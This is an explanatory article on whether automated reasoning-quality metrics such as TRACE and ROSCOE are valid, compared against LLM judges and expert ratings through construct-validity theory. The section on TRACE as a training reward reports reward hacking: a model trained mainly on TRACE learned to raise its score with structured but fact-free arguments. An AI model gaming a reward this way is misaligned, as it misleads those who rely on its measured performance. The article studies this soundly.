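# Validating automated reasoning-quality metrics against language model judges

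## Reasoning metrics, judge models and the idea of validity

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before or with its answer. It may be three lines of working for a school arithmetic problem or a long attempted proof for an olympiad problem. Models solve some kinds of problems better when they write a trace, and people read traces to find out where a solution went wrong. Nobody can read all of them, so researchers have built automated scores for the quality of the reasoning. A common way to show that a score works is to correlate it with another language model's ratings of the same traces. How much that correlation proves is a question of validity, a subject that psychologists worked out for tests of intelligence and personality.

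### Right answers, wrong steps

The simplest way to grade reasoning is to check only the final answer, but this can miss errors in the steps. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model had to explain what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. The model wrote that the Moon is a kind of moon and Earth a kind of planet, and concluded that both are planets. It then wrote that gravity causes orbits, and answered "Earth's gravity". The answer is right, but the first step is false and does not support it.

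In competition mathematics, language models reach correct answers through invalid proofs often enough to change how the models compare. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 people with olympiad experience to grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. For 112 problems with a checkable final answer, they kept only the solutions with the right answer and had the graders check whether the proofs were valid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 percent of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30 percent. Of o3's answers, 59.5 percent came with a correct proof.

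Reasoning over documents has the same problem. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had annotators label every step of 437 traces according to whether the supplied text supported it. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5 percent still reached the correct answer. The rate could be quite different in ordinary traces, because Pham and colleagues chose hard cases on which three language models had disagreed. They also found that some traces with no unsupported step end in a wrong answer.

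Developers care about this because they have trained models by rewarding correct final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". To address this, they trained a second model to grade the whole proof.

### Constructs, criteria and a thermometer

A metric is any rule that turns a reasoning trace into a number. A composite metric combines several measured features of the trace into one score. A judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs such as reasoning traces, and its score can itself be part of a composite. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, built composites for tasks such as travel planning by taking candidates from a bank of 48 published metrics, adding new ones that a language model scores, and fitting weights so that the total followed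 human ratings.

All these numbers stand in for reasoning quality, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. To validate a metric, researchers compare it with another measure, called the criterion. For reasoning traces, the criterion might be expert ratings, a judge model's ratings or an outcome such as a correct answer.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the thermometer to explain how a metric relates to the criterion used to validate it. People first judged temperature by touch, so touch was the criterion, and a column of mercury was of interest because it rose when things felt hotter. Observers then found that they agreed well on mercury readings, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then touch no longer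 mattered much as a criterion, and the thermometer had turned out to be the better measure of temperature.

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same score to the same item. A reliable thermometer gives the same reading each time it is dipped in the same pan of water, even if that reading is always four degrees too high. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree, as when the readings of a mercury thermometer and a gas thermometer rise and fall together. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. If a thermometer's readings followed the humidity of the room, we would doubt that it measured temperature, and a reasoning metric that followed the length of the trace would raise the same doubt. Psychologists later arranged both kinds of evidence in one table, the multitrait-multimethod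 matrix.

Human graders also make errors. In the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, two graders agreed on 90.4 percent of the proofs that both had marked. Suppose each grader errs independently at a rate *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, which gives an error rate of about 5 percent. If both graders tend to overlook the same subtle gaps, however, their errors are not independent, and the true error rate is higher.

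Checking a metric against a criterion usually means computing a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It depends on the sizes of the scores, so a few extreme items can change it a lot. A rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the items. It ignores the distances between scores, so a metric can reach 1 even if its score for every trace is far from the human score.

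### Why one correlation is not enough

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl held that investigators must study it whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality they want to measure. Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs to know just the coefficient and the conditions of the study. Calling the test a measure of anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat at failure. If the test measures anxiety, it should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, and scores should differ between diagnosed groups in the expected order. It should *not* correlate with vocational aims,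 and of these results, this one would be the strongest evidence against the ambition explanation.

Correlation with a criterion is one of several kinds of evidence for validity. Cronbach and Meehl also list how a test's items relate to one another, how stable scores are over time, how deliberate interventions affect scores, and how people arrive at their responses. They doubted that a single coefficient could usually summarize this evidence, though correlations can sometimes set bounds on how much of the variation in scores reflects the construct. For example, suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a proposed test of it correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that draws partly on creativity, a tentative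 lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36 percent. Together, the two correlations give a wide range for that share, from 36 to 84 percent.

The criterion may also be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain figure are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. If the ratings and the test correlate, the proper conclusion is that they share some common factor, and calling one of them "the criterion" adds nothing. The same argument applies when a language model's ratings are the criterion for a reasoning metric.

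A common factor may not be the one people had in mind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied these ideas to benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. When researchers used psychologists' statistical methods to extract underlying capabilities from benchmark scores, the capabilities often turned out to be stand-ins for model size.

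### Three uses of a judge

Papers on reasoning use judges in three ways, and the evidence each use needs is different.

A judge model can itself be the metric. Shao and colleagues compared DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 proof problems and graded the proofs with a verifier they had trained. The verifier analysed each proof eight times, and the majority verdict alone determined the grade. The verifier had also supplied the reward during DeepSeekMath-V2's training, which probably favours that model in this comparison. For the competition results in the same paper, mathematicians assessed the highest-scoring proofs.

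Researchers can also test the judge against people. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, an automatic grader for olympiad proofs, and compares its grades with those of human experts for 14 models. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. These correlations compare average grades per model, and averaging lets errors on single proofs cancel out, so the paper recommends human verification where individual grades matter. Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges proof by proof. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3 percent of 292 proofs, about as often as two people agreed with each other, while GPT-4.1 agreed on 61.4 percent of the same proofs. A judge's accuracy evidently depends on which model is used, so "a language model judge" is too vague a description of the instrument.

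Finally, a judge can be the criterion for validating another metric. A researcher computes the metric on a set of traces, has a judge rate the same traces, and reports the correlation as evidence that the metric works, as was done for the composite metric TRACE. This comparison involves no human ratings, so confidence in the judge has to come from earlier tests against them, which may have used a different model version or different material. For example, evidence that a judge grades olympiad proofs well does not establish that it can assess an argument about a legal document.

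### How GPT-4 came to look like a criterion

The first automated metrics for reasoning traces were validated against human judgments. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed 18 of them. Some turn each step into a vector and measure how close it lies to the sentences of the problem, on the assumption that a step unlike anything in the problem may be made up. Others use a small classifier to estimate whether two sentences contradict each other, and a few score grammar and fluency. Golovneva and colleagues first tested the metrics on sound reasoning that they had deliberately corrupted, where the best correlations were often above 0.9. They then tested them on traces from GPT-3-era models, using five expert annotators' ratings of overall quality and specific errors. These correlations were mostly moderate, even though the paper reports the highest value across error types.

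Prasad and colleagues tested ReCEval against the same annotations. ReCEval scores whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether it brings the answer closer, and a chain gets the score of its worst step. Its correlation with the annotators' ratings of overall quality was 0.36 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 0.28 for the best earlier metric. On DROP, which asks questions about a paragraph, it was 0.22, compared with 0.19.

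These figures are values of Somers' D, a rank correlation suited to human ratings with many ties. Among pairs of traces that people scored differently, it is the share that the metric puts in the same order as people did, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. For a metric that never produces ties, a value of 0.36 means that 68 percent of these pairs are in the right order. Guessing would get 50 percent right, so this was an improvement on low earlier scores.

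He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, asked GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) to rate traces from 1 to 5. They used 756 of the traces that the ROSCOE annotators had rated, drawn from GSM8K, DROP, e-SNLI (which asks whether one sentence follows from another) and Cosmos QA (which tests common sense). They also tried a longer prompt, SocREval, which has GPT-4 write its own answer first, then analyse the trace and score it. The table shows Somers' D between the scores and the human ratings of overall quality.

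| Dataset | ROSCOE, without reference solutions | ReCEval | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, SocREval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| e-SNLI | 0.30 | – | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 0.22 | – | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Cosmos QA | 0.18 | – | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.26 | – | 0.40 | 0.58 |

He and colleagues gave ROSCOE an advantage by using its best-performing metric on each dataset. GPT-4 with the plain prompt still beat it on all four datasets except e-SNLI. With the longer prompt, GPT-4 beat ROSCOE on all four, at little more than twice the cost of the plain prompt.

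One example shows what the longer prompt changed. Peter has 42 dollars, and each trip to the cinema costs 7 for a ticket and 7 for popcorn. The trace concludes that he can go four times, but the correct answer is three. The annotators gave it a 2 and plain GPT-4 gave it a 5. When GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, it also gave a 2. On GSM8K this step alone raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.74, while on DROP it added only 0.01. The annotators had marked down arithmetic traces with wrong answers, so a judge that works out the answer can agree with them much better without reading the steps any more closely. Some of the 0.82 may therefore reflect answer checking, which reasoning metrics were supposed to improve on.

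The agreement was also not close in absolute terms. Averaged over the four datasets, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.55 for plain GPT-4 and 0.69 with the SocREval prompt, but the judge matched the annotators' score exactly only 48 and 52 percent of the time, respectively. It also made some odd mistakes. Under one prompt, it marked down a correct solution for stating that 25 percent more than 4 points is 5 points, "while it should be 5 points".

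He and colleagues also left open whether GPT-4 could judge reasoning as good as its own, since all the traces came from the weaker GPT-3 family. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that it could. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models on one another's proofs and their own, and three were least accurate on the proofs they had written themselves.

GPT-4 is still an attractive judge because it needs only a prompt, while ROSCOE needed five experts and a detailed annotation scheme. GPT-4's scores also followed the experts' ratings more closely than the metrics built for the purpose did. Someone with a new metric could now skip the experts and report its correlation with GPT-4 instead.

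## How a composite reasoning score is built and tested: the TRACE metric

Kim and Yang (2026) tested their metric, TRACE, in three ways. They compared its scores with GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of responses, compared them with accuracy on benchmarks, and used TRACE as a reward in training. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand once each sentence of a trace has its labels.

### Labelling the sentences

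TRACE measures the structure of the argument in a reasoning trace. Six of its eight labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into parts such as a claim, the data that support it and the warrant that connects the two. The other two draw on the psychologist John Flavell's theory of metacognition, or how people keep track of their own thinking.

A program called spaCy splits the trace into sentences. TRACE-DeBERTa, a small language model that Kim and Yang trained as a classifier, then gives each sentence a confidence between 0 and 1 for every label. A sentence receives every label with a confidence above 0.5, so it can have several labels or none. The last column of the table shows how many points a sentence with only that label earns in the first half of the TRACE score.

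| Label | Role of the sentence | Points if it is the only label |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States a conclusion or answer | 1 |
| Data | Gives a fact, an observation or information from the problem | 1 |
| Warrant | Connects the data to a claim | 1 |
| Backing | Supports a warrant with a definition, theorem or principle | 1 |
| Evaluation | Judges whether the reasoning is good or correct | 1 |
| Qualifier | Expresses certainty or uncertainty | 0 |
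| Rebuttal | Raises a counterargument, exception or alternative | 0 |
| Monitoring | Checks progress or notices an error | 0 |

The classifier takes a single sentence as input, according to the model card for *TRACE-DeBERTa-v3-base* from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), where Kim and Yang work. The input leaves out the problem and the earlier steps, so the classifier cannot check whether a sentence is true or follows from what came before.

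### From labels to a score

The first half of the score is state validity. Kim and Yang drew up a list of ten allowed states. Five are the single labels that earn a point in the table, and the others are pairs: claim with data, claim with evaluation, data with warrant, warrant with backing, and backing with evaluation. Each sentence earns points according to how closely its labels match the nearest allowed state. The measure of closeness is Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that two sets have in common divided by the number of different labels in the two sets together. If sentence *i* has the label set *lᵢ*, and *s* stands for an allowed state, then

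*vᵢ* = the largest value of |*lᵢ* ∩ *s*| / |*lᵢ* ∪ *s*| over all allowed states *s*

State validity, *V*, is the average of *vᵢ* over all the sentences in the trace. A sentence labelled claim and qualifier shares one label with the allowed state "claim", out of two between them, so it earns 0.5. A sentence with no labels earns 0. In one of Kim and Yang's examples, "The answer is (B), which is correct" gets the labels claim and evaluation. That pair is an allowed state, so a sentence can earn a full point just by asserting that its answer is correct.

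The second half, transition coherence, depends on the order of the sentences. The calculation skips sentences without labels, then pairs every label of one sentence with every label of the next. Some of these transitions count as good, such as data to claim, warrant to claim, or monitoring to data. Others count as bad, such as monitoring followed by more monitoring, or monitoring followed by a qualifier, which Kim and Yang regard as hesitation that leads nowhere. The rest are neutral. With *G* good transitions, *B* bad ones and *T* in total,

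*C* = ½ × ((*G* − *B*) / *T* + 1)

This gives 1 if every transition is good, 0 if every transition is bad, and 0.5 if good and bad ones balance. The final score is a weighted sum:

TRACE = 0.7 × *V* + 0.3 × *C*

### Scoring a trace by hand

Suppose a problem asks how much change Lena gets if she buys four pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. The following trace is invented, with labels chosen by hand to fit the definitions.

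| Sentence | Labels | Points | Transitions from the previous sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens cost 3 dollars each, and Lena buys four. | Data | 1 | – |
| So the pens cost 12 dollars. | Claim | 1 | Data to claim: good |
| Wait, let me check how she paid. | Monitoring | 0 | Claim to monitoring: neutral |
| I think she used a 20-dollar note. | Data, qualifier | 0.5 | Monitoring to data: good; monitoring to qualifier: bad |
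| So she gets 8 dollars back. | Claim | 1 | Data to claim: good; qualifier to claim: neutral |

The points add up to 3.5 over five sentences, so *V* is 0.70. Of the six transitions, three are good and one is bad, so *C* is ½ × (2/6 + 1), or 0.67. The TRACE score is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.69.

If we delete the third sentence and the words "I think", the labels become data, claim, data, claim. *V* rises to 1, and with two good transitions out of three, *C* rises to 0.83. The score is now 0.95, although the mathematics has not changed. If we then replace 12 dollars with 15 and 8 dollars with 5, both claims become false, but the score stays at 0.95 because they are still labeled as claims.

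### Where the labels and settings came from

Kim and Yang trained the classifier on about 100,000 sentences from reasoning traces. Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labeled the sentences using definitions and a few examples. The researchers alternated between the two so that the classifier would not pick up the stylistic biases of one, though the appendix names only GPT-5.1. TRACE therefore depends on how language models identify evidence and backing, and a judge model may identify them in some of the same ways.

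Three senior researchers in language processing labelled 400 sentences to test the classifier, which achieved a macro F1 of 0.666. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of the classifier's uses of a label that the researchers agreed with, and recall, the share of the researchers' uses that the classifier found. The classifier did best on qualifiers, at 0.821, because words like "probably" are easy to spot, and worst on warrants, at 0.547. It missed about four in ten of the sentences that the researchers had labelled as monitoring.

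The three researchers also disagreed with one another fairly often. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.672, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and Yang compare this with the macro F1 of 0.666 and conclude that the classifier is close to the limit set by human disagreement. However, kappa corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison would use the F1 of one researcher's labels against another's, which they do not report.

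Random labelling errors matter little in an average over a hundred traces, though they could easily distort the score of a single short trace. Errors that depend on writing style are worse because averaging does not remove them. In the model card, KISTI gives sample scores of 0.95 for claim and 0.82 for qualifier for the sentence "Therefore, I conclude that the hypothesis is correct". Qualifiers include expressions of certainty, so this firm conclusion would earn 0.5 on those two labels, the same as a hesitant one. A model that habitually states its conclusions this way would lose points in every trace.

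Kim and Yang justify the weight of 0.7 by arguing that sentences must be sound individually before their order can matter. They also compared different weights and picked one that was close to the best on two of their own tests, the correlation with benchmark accuracy and the prediction of GPT-4.1's choices in mathematics. For the lists of good and bad transitions, they tried many combinations and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy while remaining consistent with Toulmin and Flavell. Eight labels allow 64 ordered pairs, so this search could easily have fit chance patterns in the data. They describe no benchmarks held back for a final test, so the results on these two tests are probably somewhat better than TRACE would achieve on new material.

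### Correlation with benchmark accuracy

For the first experiment, Kim and Yang ran seven models on up to 100 questions from each of 39 question sets and collected 26,320 traces. The sets ranged from school arithmetic to AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For each of the 273 pairs of model and question set, they compared the model's accuracy with its average TRACE score.

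The Pearson correlation was 0.741 (95 percent interval, 0.683 to 0.791). Three simpler measures had much weaker correlations. Trace length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, correlated at −0.147. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to GPT-2, an older model, correlated at 0.221, and MTLD, which measures vocabulary variety, correlated at −0.207. TRACE also tracked accuracy across the question sets within each model, with correlations from 0.783 for Kimi K2 Thinking to 0.914 for Qwen-Flash. Question difficulty may explain some of this, since easy questions could produce both more correct answers and tidier traces.

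TRACE looks weaker when we compare models on the same questions. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92 percent correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32 percent, but their average TRACE scores were 0.581 and 0.582. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-120B (the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models) and Qwen-Turbo each answered 99 percent correctly, but their average scores were 0.751 and 0.620.

Kim and Yang also found that individual traces leading to correct answers scored higher than those leading to incorrect answers in all six subject areas. The difference was largest in the natural sciences, at 0.071, and smallest in business, economics and law, at 0.038. Even the largest difference is about half the gap between GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-Turbo on GSM8K, where the two models were equally accurate. A user who sees one trace scored 0.62 and another scored 0.75 would therefore learn little about which answer is right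 without knowing which models wrote them.

### Predicting GPT-4.1's choices

The second experiment used a judge as the criterion. It drew on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests on which a judge model compares the responses of different models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*, built the original version from 500 prompts and found a 98.6 percent correlation with human preference rankings. That correlation is between rankings of whole models, so it does not establish that the judge is right about individual prompts, as Kim and Yang needed it to be when they used a later version, 2.0.

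On each prompt, GPT-4.1 chose between a response from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Kim and Yang then tested how often the preferred response had the higher TRACE score. They ran the same test on the three simpler measures, predicting that GPT-4.1 would prefer the longer trace, the trace with lower perplexity, or the trace with more varied vocabulary. The table shows how often, in percent, each prediction matched GPT-4.1's choice.

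| Measure | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer trace | 36.78 | 44.22 | 47.85 |
| Lower perplexity | 50.57 | 49.21 | 47.79 |
| More varied vocabulary | 58.62 | 52.96 | 53.45 |
| Higher TRACE score | 64.37 | 55.78 | 50.00 |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so TRACE did no better than chance in creative writing and only slightly better in coding. Kim and Yang call the results moderate. They point out that TRACE does not check facts, and that the classifier performs poorly on code and stories because it was trained mainly on ordinary prose and equations. They consider mathematics the fair test.

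The mathematics result may rest on very few prompts. Kim and Yang do not give the number, but the smallest that fits all four of their percentages is 87, which would make TRACE right on 56 prompts and vocabulary variety right on 51. Multiples of 87 would also fit. If the number is 87, the 95 percent interval for TRACE runs from about 54 to 74 percent, so TRACE probably does beat guessing. Its lead of five prompts over vocabulary variety is much less secure. The evidence for that lead would be strongest if the two measures differed on only five prompts and TRACE was right on all five. Even then, five tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in 16. Kim and Yang also chose the weight of 0.7 partly by looking at this test, which may account for some of the lead.

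Simply picking the response with the shorter trace does about as well as TRACE. The longer trace belonged to the preferred response on 36.78 percent of the 87 mathematics prompts, so, ignoring ties, the shorter one did on 63.22 percent, one prompt fewer than TRACE got right. In coding, picking the shorter trace would have been right 55.78 percent of the time, the same as TRACE, and in creative writing 52.15 percent, slightly more than TRACE. This rule was a reasonable bet in advance, not just in hindsight, because length had already correlated negatively with accuracy in the first experiment. Hesitation makes a trace longer and also lowers its TRACE score, which might explain why the two rules did about equally well.

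The comparison also involves only two models. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 3,903 tokens and QwQ-32B's 5,199, so choosing the shorter trace probably often meant choosing DeepSeek-R1. If GPT-4.1 usually preferred DeepSeek-R1's responses in mathematics, any measure that gave that model higher scores would appear to predict the judge's preferences. Kim and Yang do not report how often each model won. They report an average of 197 sentences per trace for DeepSeek-R1 and only 40 for QwQ-32B, or about 20 and 130 tokens per sentence respectively. The 40 could be a misprint. If it is correct, spaCy was probably passing whole paragraphs of QwQ-32B's text to the classifier as single sentences. A paragraph is likely to get many labels and so match the allowed states poorly, which would lower QwQ-32B's score however well it reasoned.

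GPT-4.1's preferences are also an imperfect criterion. GPT-4.1 graded proofs poorly in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, although choosing the better of two responses may be easier than deciding whether a proof is valid. Kim and Yang also do not say whether GPT-4.1 saw the reasoning traces or just the final responses. If it saw only the responses, the experiment compares a score for reasoning with a preference about final responses.

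### TRACE as a training reward

When KISTI (2026) announced the work, it reported the correlation with accuracy and the results of the third experiment but left out the judge test. The third experiment is an intervention, one of the kinds of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl listed. If TRACE measures good reasoning, training a model to score higher on it should make the model reason better and get more answers right.

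Kim and Yang trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on GSM8K problems. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer earned 2 points. Longer solutions earned up to 1 more point, most of it by 30 sentences, so that the model would write enough text for TRACE to score. Kim and Yang trained one version of the model on these two rewards alone and another with its TRACE score as a third reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new GSM8K problems and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

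| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.75 | 55.80 |
| Accuracy and length | 77.86 | 57.93 |
| Accuracy, length and TRACE | 84.69 | 59.90 |

Adding TRACE raised accuracy on GSM8K by almost 7 points over the version without it. This is the best evidence for the metric, because benchmark difficulty cannot explain the gain and the result does not depend on a judge's decision. The gain on ARC-Challenge was only 2 points, and Kim and Yang report one result per setting, without repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the figures vary by chance.

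It is also unclear which part of TRACE helped. When all four solutions to a problem are correct, they get the same accuracy reward, and their length rewards barely differ once they are all long. TRACE still ranks them, so the model still gets a training signal. A much cruder reward, such as a penalty for each "wait" or "maybe", might have had a similar effect. Kim and Yang did not test one, so the result is stronger evidence that TRACE is a useful reward than that the theory of argument behind it is right.

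In preliminary runs without the accuracy reward, when TRACE was the only reward, the traces shrank to a single claim followed by a little evidence, with no hedging. With TRACE and the length reward together, the model wrote long, well-structured arguments that had nothing to do with the facts of the problem. Adding the accuracy reward stopped both problems. These failures matter for validity because they show that a model can learn to raise its TRACE score while its reasoning gets worse.

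### High scores for wrong answers and low scores for right ones

Kim and Yang acknowledge that TRACE scores structure and does not measure factual correctness. They call a high score with a wrong answer a false positive, and a low score with a right answer a false negative. False positives can come from a false premise, a misread question, an arithmetic error, or picking the wrong option after sound reasoning. False negatives can come from lucky guesses, answers recalled from memory, and excessive self-doubt. They advise using TRACE where the structure of an argument matters, and being cautious with factual recall, code and stories.

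In the paper's example of a false positive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to decide whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions, and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. The model got the first part right. On the second, it reasoned that acids supply protons, which speed up the reaction, so oxygen reacts faster in acid. The correct answer was "slower". The model checked its work near the end but repeated the mistake. The trace scored 0.86, and each sentence of the mistaken argument earned a full point because it had the form of backing, a warrant or a claim.

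The false negative comes from a psychiatry question about a young man who has been withdrawn for six weeks and believes aliens send him messages through his television. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, correctly diagnosed schizophreniform disorder, but its trace scored only 0.42. Kim and Yang suggest that the model recalled the answer instead of deducing it, and that a low score can indicate this kind of unreliable reasoning.

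The trace reads better than that. It gives the rule that schizophreniform disorder requires one to six months of symptoms. It rules out brief reactive psychosis because nobody has mentioned a stressful event, and schizophrenia because six weeks is too short. Doctors also reason by elimination. Kim and Yang mark both exclusions as valid in their sentence-by-sentence table, but each earned 0 points because the classifier had labelled one as a rebuttal and the other as a rebuttal with a qualifier. The trace would have scored higher if it had given only the rule and the diagnosis.

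## How a judge model rates reasoning, and how far its ratings can be trusted

TRACE gives a claim the same points whether it is true or false. A judge model reads the problem and the whole trace, so it can in principle notice a false premise or a wrong sum. Researchers therefore use its ratings to check metrics like TRACE, but those ratings can change a great deal with the instructions, the reference material and the choice of judge model.

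### From a rubric to a number

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate traces from nine open-weight models. None of the nine came from OpenAI, which limits how much the judge can favour its own writing. For each trace, the judge receives the question, the trace with its final answer, the correct answer, and a rubric (written scoring instructions). It then rates the trace on the rubric's four dimensions, each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

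| Dimension | What earns a 5 | What costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No contradictions, and everything on topic | Logical leaps, hidden assumptions, an unjustified answer |
| Utility | Every step necessary and correct | Wrong calculations, repetition, steps that lead nowhere |
| Coherence | Each step follows naturally from the last | Abrupt transitions, missing links, poor order |
| Factuality | Every statement accurate and grounded in the problem | Invented facts, misreadings, unsupported assumptions |

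The dimensions overlap. A wrong sum can lower the scores for both utility and factuality, and an unexplained leap in reasoning can lower those for both faithfulness and coherence. The faithfulness, utility and coherence scores all correlated with one another at 0.90 or more.

To combine the four ratings, Pathak and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 and take the average. If *s* is the rating on one dimension, then

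reasoning score = the average of (*s* − 1) / 4 over the four dimensions

Two of their examples come from the same small DeepSeek model, and both end in the right answer. In the first, the model has to find the side of an octagon with the same perimeter as a hexagon whose sides are 16 cm. It multiplies 16 by 6, divides by 8 and answers 12. GPT-4o-mini gave this trace 5 on every dimension, so its score is 1. In the second, the model has to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. It first gets a factor of 4, then 12 by another method, writes that it is confused, checks the result twice more and answers 23. GPT-4o-mini gave this trace 2 on every dimension, so its score is 0.25.

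The second trace may not deserve such a low score. The model caught its own mistake and confirmed the correction in a different way, which a teacher might welcome. But the rubric counts contradictions and repeated work as faults, so a judge can follow it exactly and still penalize a model for checking its work. TRACE has a similar bias against self-checking.

Averaging the ratings can also obscure what went wrong. In another example, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning had to work out how many pages a day someone reads if a 249-page book takes three days. It correctly got 83, then repeated variations on "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. It was rated 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility, 1 for coherence and 5 for factuality, for a score of 0.31. A fairly orderly trace built on invented facts, rated 3, 3, 2 and 1 in the same order, would get the same score.

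The judge is instructed to check each step against all four criteria but to output only four numbers, so readers can't see which steps lowered the ratings.

The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average of these ratings over a model's most confident traces. Each model writes 16 traces per problem. To measure confidence, Pathak and colleagues take the least probable tenth of the tokens in a trace and average the probabilities the model assigned to them. They keep the most confident 10 percent of traces on each benchmark and have the judge rate a random 50 of those. The resulting ranking differs a lot from a ranking by accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the highest accuracy, came seventh, and the small DeepSeek model rose from eighth to second. The 13,500 ratings in the main evaluation cost about 12 dollars.

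### How closely the judge matched people

Pathak and colleagues used the judge itself as the metric, so they tested it against people. Ten annotators each rated 50 traces using the same four-dimension rubric, without seeing the judge's scores. This gave 2,000 pairs of scores. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.73, and 78 percent of the judge's scores were within one point of the annotator's.

"Within one point" is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. Two raters who picked scores at random, with all five equally likely, would meet it 52 percent of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs). This standard can also hide a lot of disagreement. When Pathak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with two other judges, GPT-4o's score was within one point of GPT-4o-mini's 82 percent of the time but exactly the same only 50 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 75 and 41 percent.

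The correlation of 0.73 is better evidence, but we don't know how it compares with the agreement between two human annotators, because only one person rated each trace. If two annotators' scores would have correlated at 0.75, the judge is nearly as good as another person, but if they would have correlated at 0.95, it is much worse.

The annotators and the judge also saw the correct answer, so both could mark down traces that ended in a wrong answer and agree quite well without reading the steps closely. The same problem arose when He and colleagues tested GPT-4 on arithmetic. Computing the correlation only on traces with correct answers would show how much of the 0.73 comes from checking answers.

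### Judging with and without expert steps

A correct final answer gives the judge little information about which steps should lead to it. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how much a fuller reference helps. They collected 500 difficult medical questions, and medical experts wrote out the reasoning behind each answer as a list of steps. Twelve models answered the questions and explained their reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini judged the explanations in two ways.

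With the reference, the judge received the question, the explanation and one expert step at a time, and labeled each step as supported by the explanation or not. The score was the share of expert steps labeled as supported. Without the reference, the judge received only the question and the explanation. It estimated how many steps the question required and how many of them the explanation covered, and the score was the number covered divided by the number required.

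In one case, a patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a fever and a cough, and the task is to name the likely microbe. The experts listed three steps: the test results suggest a bacterial infection, the patient probably has pneumonia caught in hospital, and the most common cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B got the first two steps right but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scored 2/3.

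The table compares the two methods with the experts' scores. The middle column gives the lowest and highest average score among the twelve models, and the last column gives the range of Pearson correlations with the experts' scores.

| Who scored the reasoning | Average scores | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini with expert steps | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
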